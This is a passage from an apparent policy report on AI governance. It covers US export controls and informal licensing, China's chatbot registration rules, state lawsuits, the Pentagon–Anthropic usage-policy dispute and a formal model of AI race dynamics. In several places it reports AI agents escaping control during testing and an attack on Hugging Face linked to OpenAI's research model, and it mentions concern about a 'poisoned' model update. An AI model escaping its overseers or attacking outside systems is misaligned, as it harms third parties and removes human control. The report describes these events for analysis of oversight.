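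The letter barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so an export control can apply to a product that never leaves the country. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July.

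In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that an unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the weaknesses. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a disagreement over how serious the flaw was. Cody reads the reversal as a sign that the restriction could not last while similar abilities were available elsewhere. The reversal may equally mean that officials got what they wanted, since Anthropic added safeguards.

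OpenAI was the next company to meet government resistance. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Reports emerged on 8 July that the administration had cleared a wide release.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

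Adam Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner, who works at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, made the argument at length in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In Conner's view, no single step created a licensing regime, but the government now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, came to much the same conclusion.

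The order's disclaimer appears to contradict this but does not, because it limits only how people may read one section of the order. The Commerce Department acted under export law, which the order did not change. The government could therefore comply fully with the disclaimer and still remove a model, so the disclaimer did not protect Anthropic.

Under an ordinary licensing system, a developer has to ask permission, an official can refuse it, and going ahead without it brings a penalty. The government's action in Anthropic's case was closer to a product recall, because Fable was already on sale. OpenAI's case fits licensing better, because the company showed officials the model, held back the wide release it had planned, and waited 12 days for approval.

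The penalty is harder to establish, because no published rule required OpenAI to wait. Conner infers that OpenAI had noted what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. This is plausible, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the limited release as "bad news", which suggests that the company would not have chosen it.

Just Security published the legal objection that a permit system would need statutory authority, that the order invokes none, and that courts would quickly block any attempt to run one. This is a strong argument that such a system would be unlawful, but a weaker one that no such system exists, because a court can only block what somebody challenges, and a developer that wants to release its model next week has little reason to sue.

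"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of how GPT-5.6 reached the public. It is unclear whether the term describes a lasting system, mainly because the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and then declined to publish it. Conner's case would be much weaker if a developer released a covered model without approval and faced no consequences.

An informal system may also treat developers worse than a formal one. A company that applies for a licence can usually read the criteria, expect an answer by a certain date and appeal against a refusal. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that the test for which models the government will review should at least be public, even if the detailed benchmarks remain classified.

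### Registration in China

China required approval for chatbots long before the US government was accused of doing so. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services for the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads their enforcement. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots, the company must carry out a security assessment and register with the regulator. Officials can hold up a registration until they are satisfied, so registration works much like a licence.

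A 2024 technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, starting with political content that breaches "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also needs questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content, some visible to users and others hidden in the file's data.

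These tests cover what a model tells people much more than what it could help them do. The 2024 standard mentions models that deceive humans or copy themselves, and the possible use of AI to make weapons, but sets no capability threshold for any of these. A chatbot could answer political questions perfectly and still be very good at breaking into computers.

The measures also exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. If a Chinese developer's agents had escaped from an internal test, the measures would not have covered the incident, just as Europe's rules may not cover OpenAI's, although China's general cybersecurity law would still apply. Unlike most governments, China already examines services before release, so its regulator could add tests for severe risks without creating a new approval process.

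### Lawsuits and investigations

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Bonta, the attorney general, was able to sue without a law on AI by using the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which protects rights that a whole community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments badly and misled the public about its safety practices.

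A court case can reveal information that a company has not disclosed voluntarily. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta's office had subpoenaed the company in September. No court has yet tested the claim.

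OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The incidents at Anthropic and Google give this some support. But the reply is better as a complaint about fairness than as a defence, because the deception claim concerns what OpenAI itself told the public.

The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its operating company. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be only $400,000. But courts can count far more violations, as they did in a California consumer law case over surgical mesh, where Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million because each of its many deceptive communications counted as a violation. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI give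 up any profits from the conduct and change how it works, which may matter more than the penalty.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, is using similar powers. CBS News reported in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so a company's published promises are useful evidence. This creates an awkward incentive for developers to promise less, because those that do are harder to accuse of deception.

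Public Citizen and other non-profit groups have filed a far more ambitious lawsuit, asking a court to block further development of the most advanced models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, Claims Journal reported in November. The groups also rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

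The groups face obstacles that Bonta does not. Private parties can normally sue under this law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice, and fear of a future catastrophe is hard to present as such a loss. A judge may also think that legislators should decide whether to halt an industry. The warnings show that executives knew of the danger, but knowing of it is not in itself illegal.

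Lawsuits can force companies to hand over evidence and money after an accident, but they are slow. California's came four months after the attack. Lawsuits also depend on someone outside the company learning what happened, so an escape recorded only in a company's internal logs would not lead to one.

### Written law and official discretion

The speed of the Commerce Department's action in June is hard to match. Its order removing Fable 5 came three days after the release. Europe could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until two years after adopting them, and New York's law will take effect about 18 months after the legislature first passed it. If Fable had really been dangerous, a process as slow as Europe's or New York's would have been useless.

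Legislation can give officials emergency powers in advance. The AI Office, for example, can order a recall under a published law. Nobody yet knows how quickly its small staff could gather the evidence needed for a recall.

Written law is more predictable than case-by-case intervention. A developer can estimate the computing power for its next model and know months ahead which European and Californian duties will apply, which it cannot do with a classified benchmark. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the American approach a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. However, companies can plan to stay below a published threshold, and the threshold can go out of date.

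Some secrecy about hacking tests is sensible, and California also keeps its incident reports confidential. But California's legal requirements are public, while the developers' customers and most of Congress cannot read the federal framework. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that several senators wrote to the administration on 3 August, two days after the framework's deadline.

Conner worries most about political abuse. A president could give one party early access to a powerful model before an election, or delay a model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, but some critics think that abuse has already happened. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was punishing Anthropic, with which it had been feuding over military use of the company's models.

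The evidence for that motive is mixed. Amazon's warning gave officials a real security concern before they acted, and OpenAI soon faced restrictions without any comparable feud. Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Officials could have sent the letter of 12 June in good faith or out of vindictiveness, and Anthropic would have been without its product for three weeks either way.

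The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that a government with the power to approve models can demand concessions on their output. It points to China, where officials decide what content AI products may give citizens. The US government has not gone nearly that far, but a developer waiting for approval would find it hard to refuse a quiet request about content.

Legislation also has political weaknesses, which arise earlier in the process and can leave a law predictable but weak. California and New York both cut their fines by at least 90% before their laws took their present form, and Europe has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI.

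The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote to overturn the decision. Such a law would keep most of the speed of the June action and make the power harder to abuse. Judges would have to assess classified evidence about a technology they do not know well, and might defer to the government. But officials would have to give reasons, which they could largely avoid doing in June.

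### How the rules reach companies elsewhere

The EU uses access to its market to bind foreign companies. The AI Act applies to any company that supplies a model there, wherever it is based, and foreign companies must appoint a representative in the EU (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024). Fines depend on worldwide turnover, so a company with few European customers can still face a large one. Developers usually find it easier to test one model thoroughly than to build a second for Europe, so customers elsewhere also benefit from the tests done for Europe. A developer can also choose not to release a model in Europe.

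California law affects AI models used all over the world because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. China's Interim Measures let its regulator have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules.

American export law has the longest reach, because it can apply to foreigners wherever they are. When Anthropic switched off Fable, British and Japanese users lost access without any decision by their own governments. RUSI sees a wider shift in which decisions about who may use the strongest models are made by national security officials instead of through open politics. This gives countries without frontier developers a reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model as a fallback, a result Washington is very unlikely to have intended.

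Open weights limit nearly all these powers. Europe's duties for systemic-risk models apply to open models too, but a recall cannot remove copies that are already public. A developer with no staff, property or paying customers in Europe or America could also ignore the fines.

| Instrument | What it requires | Whom it covers | Who enforces it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Suppliers to the EU of models above 10²⁵ operations, or named by the Commission | AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million; restriction or recall |
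| EU Code of Practice | A safety framework, reports on models, set deadlines for incidents | Companies that sign | AI Office, through the Act | No separate fine; the Act's penalties apply |
| California's SB 53 | Published framework and risk reports; incident reports in 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Mainly developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in revenue | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
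| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published framework; incident reports in 72 hours | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | State attorney general and a new office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| June 2026 executive order | Nothing compulsory; offers up to 30 days of government testing | Models the NSA director designates | Nobody, formally | No stated penalty |
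| Export controls of 12 June 2026 | No access for foreign nationals | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, until the government lifted the controls | Commerce Department | Criminal penalties |
| China's generative AI rules | Security assessment, registration, labels | Services for the public in China | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Orders to correct, suspension, blocking of foreign services |
| Consumer and nuisance law in California | No unfair or deceptive practices; no harm to shared public rights | Any business | State attorney general; some private parties | $2,500 per violation, loss of profits, court orders |

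## Government as customer: who may limit the use of a model

The governments that regulate AI developers also buy from them. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Regulators usually want developers to add precautions, but a government buying a model may want some removed. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over two restrictions on the use of Claude, and the dispute is still in the courts.

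### Usage policies and legal limits

A *usage policy* is a set of contractual limits on what customers may do with a supplier's model. It binds only the customers who accepted it, and normally only the supplier can enforce it, so an agency can escape it by changing supplier. The US Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches, by contrast, is a legal limit on the state. It binds every agency whatever software it uses, and people whose rights an agency violates can go to court.

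A usage policy is only a promise by the customer, unlike technical safeguards such as trained refusals and monitors. The fullest public record of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In it, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its policy on the Pentagon's systems or see the military's prompts.

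Usage policies are weakest for open-weight models, because the developer cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a chatbot on Meta's Llama, although Meta's licence banned military use.

### The limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

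In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its two restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to wage war on its own, and that legislators had not written surveillance law with AI in mind.

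The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The dispute was therefore about who should make the final decision if such a use were ever planned.

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would treat the company as a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to get Claude without the restrictions.

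Amodei publicly refused the terms on 26 February. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to them. Anthropic had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

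Hegseth signed the designation afterwards, on 3 March, relying on two statutes and a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations. Michael cited Anthropic's refusal of the terms, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the danger that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation.

He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record connected this to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

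### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under one of the two statutes. Judge Lin, in the other court, suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the statute reserved to it, and on 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one.

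| | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A defence procurement law that Congress first passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
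| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's rights | Lawful given the urgency, and any error did no harm |
| Result | Struck down the designation and the wider bans | Upheld the designation |

The government's account of the danger changed during the case. Michael first told Lin that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, the government said its real concern was a "poisoned" new version. Lin took the change as a sign that the security argument was a pretext. She also pointed out that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before use.

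The D.C. Circuit majority thought the concern about new versions was enough to uphold the Pentagon's blacklisting, because the military will need newer models and Anthropic shapes how each of them behaves. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Under the majority's reading of the 2018 law, Anthropic's motives did not matter.

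Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the two statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the courts contradict each other about why the government acted. Lin's explanation fits the wider bans better, because a refused contract term cannot explain why a company that sells boots to the army should be barred from using Claude for its payroll. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion, which covered Claude's place in the Pentagon's own supply chain, and the refused term could plausibly account for that.

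Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive sabotage, not a contractor's open enforcement of terms that the government dislikes. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words supported a different reading.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling could turn a defence against foreign spies into a way to coerce contractors. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court, but the concern is reasonable. Every developer shapes its models through training, so the majority's definition could cover almost any AI supplier that has a dispute with the Pentagon.

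For now, Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated business, while the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it, because since 2018 it had reversed three panel rulings that favoured the executive.

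The administration has been inconsistent about Anthropic. Curi (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist in early September after comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos in April.

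### What rival developers did

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Axios reported in February that xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic.

OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it addressed them differently. Its contract let the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes and referred to existing laws and military policies. OpenAI also kept the models on its own cloud service, where it controlled the safeguards. After criticism, it added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and Sam Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

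Amodei told his staff in a leaked memo that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", and later apologised for the memo's tone. His criticism has some force where OpenAI's contract merely repeats the law, because Anthropic considered the law inadequate. But OpenAI kept technical control that Anthropic lacked, and a safeguard that works may protect people better than a promise nobody can check. On the D.C. Circuit's reading, that control could make OpenAI a supply-chain risk if the Pentagon came to dislike how the company used it.

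Many people in the industry took Anthropic's side in court even though their employers could gain from its exclusion. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacity, and four technology trade associations filed another, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The associations' members feared similar treatment.

### The case for leaving lawful uses to the government

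Hegseth's position rests on an argument about democracy:

1. Somebody has to decide which lawful military uses of AI are acceptable.
2. In a democracy, that decision belongs to officials whom voters can remove, and not to company executives.
3. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of the decision away from those officials.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, supported the government in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses once the military depends on its product. On this view, a company that sells to the military should accept every lawful use or not sell at all.

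Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to phone them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. His account helps his side, because a commander can plan around a flat ban. An exception that depends on a phone call gives an executive a say in a particular operation, which is much closer to the veto Hegseth complained about. An offer of exceptions is still more generous than a flat ban, and Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic had sought any power over operations beyond the usage policy.

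The best objection is to the third premise, because refusing to supply something does not stop the state from doing it. The Pentagon can buy from another company or build its own system, and Congress can pass a law. As Lin wrote in March, if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026)).

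The strength of this objection depends on how many suppliers there are. DW reports that Anthropic was the only AI company cleared for confidential military use before the dispute, so its refusal mattered. It mattered much less once xAI and OpenAI had agreed to do classified work. Even if the whole argument is sound, it justifies only ending a contract, not forbidding other companies from dealing with the supplier.

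The phrase "elected government" also overstates how democratically the rule was made. Congress never voted on it. Hegseth, whom the president appointed, introduced it in a memo, and the next secretary could withdraw it with another memo.

### The case for a supplier's right to refuse

Anthropic's supporters start from commercial freedom and add a claim about the law:

1. A supplier may normally choose what it sells and on what terms.
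2. A developer often knows better than its customer where a model fails.
3. Some dangerous uses are lawful only because legislators wrote the rules before AI made those uses practical.

Until the law catches up, they conclude, a supplier may rule out such uses itself.

Surveillance is the clearest example of the third premise. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from commercial data brokers, often without a warrant. Officials would once have needed an enormous staff to turn millions of these records into profiles of individuals. A model can do much of that work cheaply, so a practical limit on surveillance disappears without a change in the law.

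No American statute specifically bans autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can revise it. Governments did not agree to start drafting international rules until November 2026.

Critics can accept all this and still deny that executives should fill the gap. Anthropic's policy protected Americans from mass surveillance but not foreigners, and the company alone chose whom to protect. Another company's owner could use the same freedom to stop a disaster agency from using a model in places whose politics the owner dislikes. A refusal also protects the public only as long as every capable supplier refuses, and in this case a rival signed within hours.

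This objection is strong against moral limits but weaker against technical ones. A parachute maker that refuses to certify its product above a certain speed is not making defence policy. Amodei defended the ban on autonomous warfare mainly as a judgement about what Claude could do reliably. Such a limit should expire when the model becomes reliable enough, and the customer can ask to see the test results. His case against surveillance depended much more on civil rights, on which a developer has no special expertise.

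Both sides agree that a company may refuse to sell to the government at all. They disagree about whether it may sell for some purposes and not others, as most businesses do without controversy. The practical argument for allowing this is that both sides may be worse off otherwise, because if developers cannot refuse particular uses, the most cautious will leave military work to the least cautious.

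### Maven and the school in Minab

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to identify objects in drone footage with AI, and Google was one of the suppliers. In 2018, after thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest, Google decided not to renew its contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. The programme continued with other companies, above all Palantir, and grew into a system that helps commanders find and choose targets.

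The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Maven reportedly still ran Claude, which the ban allowed during a six-month phase-out.

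The causes of the strike are in dispute. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

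Amodei's ignorance is credible, because Lin found that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude. But the arrangement that kept Anthropic out of the chain of command also kept it from learning about failures, and a company that cannot find out what its model did cannot correct the fault or explain it to the victims.

Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have prevented the strike. The school was not in America, and a system in which people approve each target is not fully autonomous. The dispute was only about the most extreme uses the military might make of the model, but the most serious known harm came from a system that both sides treated as permissible.

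A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. Reviewers did not necessarily rush, since many teams may have worked in parallel for much longer on each target, and planners may have prepared the list weeks before. But a reviewer with little time and no independent source can do little more than confirm what the screen shows. To assess the human decision, investigators would need to know how long reviewers spent on the school, what information they saw, and whether they could check its date.

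Each suspected cause would make a different party responsible. If an old database listed the building as a military site, the officials who maintained the database failed in their duty, and even a model that summarised the entry correctly would have repeated the mistake. If somebody raised a warning and commanders ignored it, the commanders were at fault. If the software hid the age of its data or ranked the target too highly, Palantir would share the responsibility, and so might Anthropic if Claude produced the ranking. More than one of these causes could have contributed.

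The Pentagon is accountable in every case, because it chose the system, set the pace and ordered the strike. It also holds the records needed to settle the question. The families are unlikely to win compensation in court, because American law bars most claims over combat and judges have extended some of that protection to contractors. They would depend on a voluntary payment from the government.

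### Chinese companies, the military and the party

No leading Chinese developer is known to have publicly fought the military over a usage policy. That is weak evidence of their views, because a company in China has no comparable way to sue the military and has good reason to keep any disagreement quiet.

Chinese law gives the state a strong position. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. Companies must also provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate inside them. These rules show what officials can demand, but not how often they demand it or how companies respond.

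Procurement records show that many private Chinese companies sell AI to the military, as many American ones do. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, analysed 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes were still the leading suppliers, but nearly three-quarters of the organisations that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership. Most of the private suppliers are not frontier developers.

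The evidence about frontier developers is harder to interpret. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen tenders from the Chinese military that year had mentioned DeepSeek, and that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown off a military vehicle that used its models. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, the military and Norinco could have done this without the company's help. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services and would probably continue to do so, but the official's evidence is not public.

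The US government has made similar accusations against other companies. In January 2025 it put Z.ai on an export blacklist for allegedly helping to modernise China's military, and that same month the Pentagon listed Tencent as a Chinese military company. Both companies objected. Washington has a strategic interest in making such claims and the companies have a commercial interest in denying them, so contracts and technical records deserve more weight than either side's statements.

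The licence for DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, forbade military use "in any way". When DeepSeek released R1 a month later, it switched to a standard open-source licence with no such restriction. It may simply have wanted a licence that programmers already knew. The ban would have been hard to enforce anyway, as Meta had found with Llama.

In 2022 the robot maker Unitree joined American and European companies in an open letter promising not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots. Two years later, Chinese state television showed soldiers on exercise with robot dogs that carried rifles and looked like Unitree's. The company said it did not sell to the military. If that is true and the robots were Unitree's, the army got them through somebody else, and the promise had no effect on how it used them.

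## Competition between states: why it can lower safety

The United States and China both want AI for their armed forces, and American policy treats AI as a race the country must win. Critics worry about *race dynamics*, the pressure to cut precautions when competitors want to be first and fear their rivals may not wait. States do not train frontier models themselves, but they pass this pressure on to developers through what they demand, pay for and excuse.

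The critics' argument has four premises:

1. A state that leads in AI gains a decisive advantage over its rivals.
2. Precautions cost speed.
3. Neither state can check whether the other is holding back.
4. Each state fears its rival's victory more than an accident.

Each state therefore cuts precautions, although both would be better off if neither did.

Coming second would be closer to an ordinary commercial loss if a lead were not decisive. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which abilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and why a better model would outweigh factories, energy and alliances. America's lead of four to eight months has not brought it anything like domination so far. But the leading developers now use AI to help build their next models, so a small lead could start to grow by itself. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*,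 Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that even a race without a finishing line creates pressure, because whoever slows down may fall behind.

Developers have a reason to skip precautions that slow them down, because a rival can catch up during the months a developer spends on testing. Some precautions don't slow development, and a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. Accidents also cause delays, as when OpenAI had to halt its research model after the attack on Hugging Face.

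If each state could check on the other, it could hold back as long as its rival did and resume if the rival cheated. It would also be less likely to race because it overestimated its rival's progress. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) cite Albert Einstein's remark, published in *Newsweek* in 1947, that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

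A state that feared an accident more than defeat might want everyone to stop. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model countries that weigh losing to a rival against losing control of the technology, and conclude that a moratorium can be in a country's self-interest. However, even rivals that fear an accident more than defeat may cut precautions if they mind losing enough, so the argument doesn't need the premise that states fear defeat more.

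### A race in numbers

The best-known formal model of such a race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. The teams can stand for companies or states.

Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

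A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. How careful the leader can afford to be depends on what the follower would do in response:

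- If the follower stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the follower can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*.
- To overtake, the follower has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It then wins, but its AI works with a probability of only about *s* − Δ, so that is also what it can expect to get.

Overtaking pays if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore raises its safety to Δ/*e* and stops there, because any more would tempt the follower to overtake. If Δ/*e* is greater than 1, the leader can afford complete safety. In short:

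*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*)

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

For example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The follower could win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of about 0.3. It already gets 0.3 (half of 0.6) by staying behind, so it has nothing to gain from cutting safety.

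Both teams lose from this rivalry. If the follower could credibly promise not to overtake, the leader could choose complete safety, which would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.6 to 1 and the follower's from 0.3 to 0.5. At an enmity of 1, though, the follower gets nothing whoever wins, so it would have no reason to make the promise unless the leader offered something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain of this kind, in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries.

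Armstrong and colleagues do not consider an enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. With two teams and full information, this higher enmity would not make the race more dangerous, because at an enmity of 1 the leader has already cut its precautions so far that even a follower that took no precautions could not overtake it.

More teams make the race more dangerous in most versions of the model. If capabilities vary between 0 and 1, enmity is 1 and every team knows the others' capabilities, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 programmes in 37 countries researching artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities). Few of them were near the frontier, so far fewer teams matter to the race.

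The model is useful for showing which changes help. For example, halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. But its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1, and a team that took no precautions would not necessarily cause a disaster.

### What rivals know about each other

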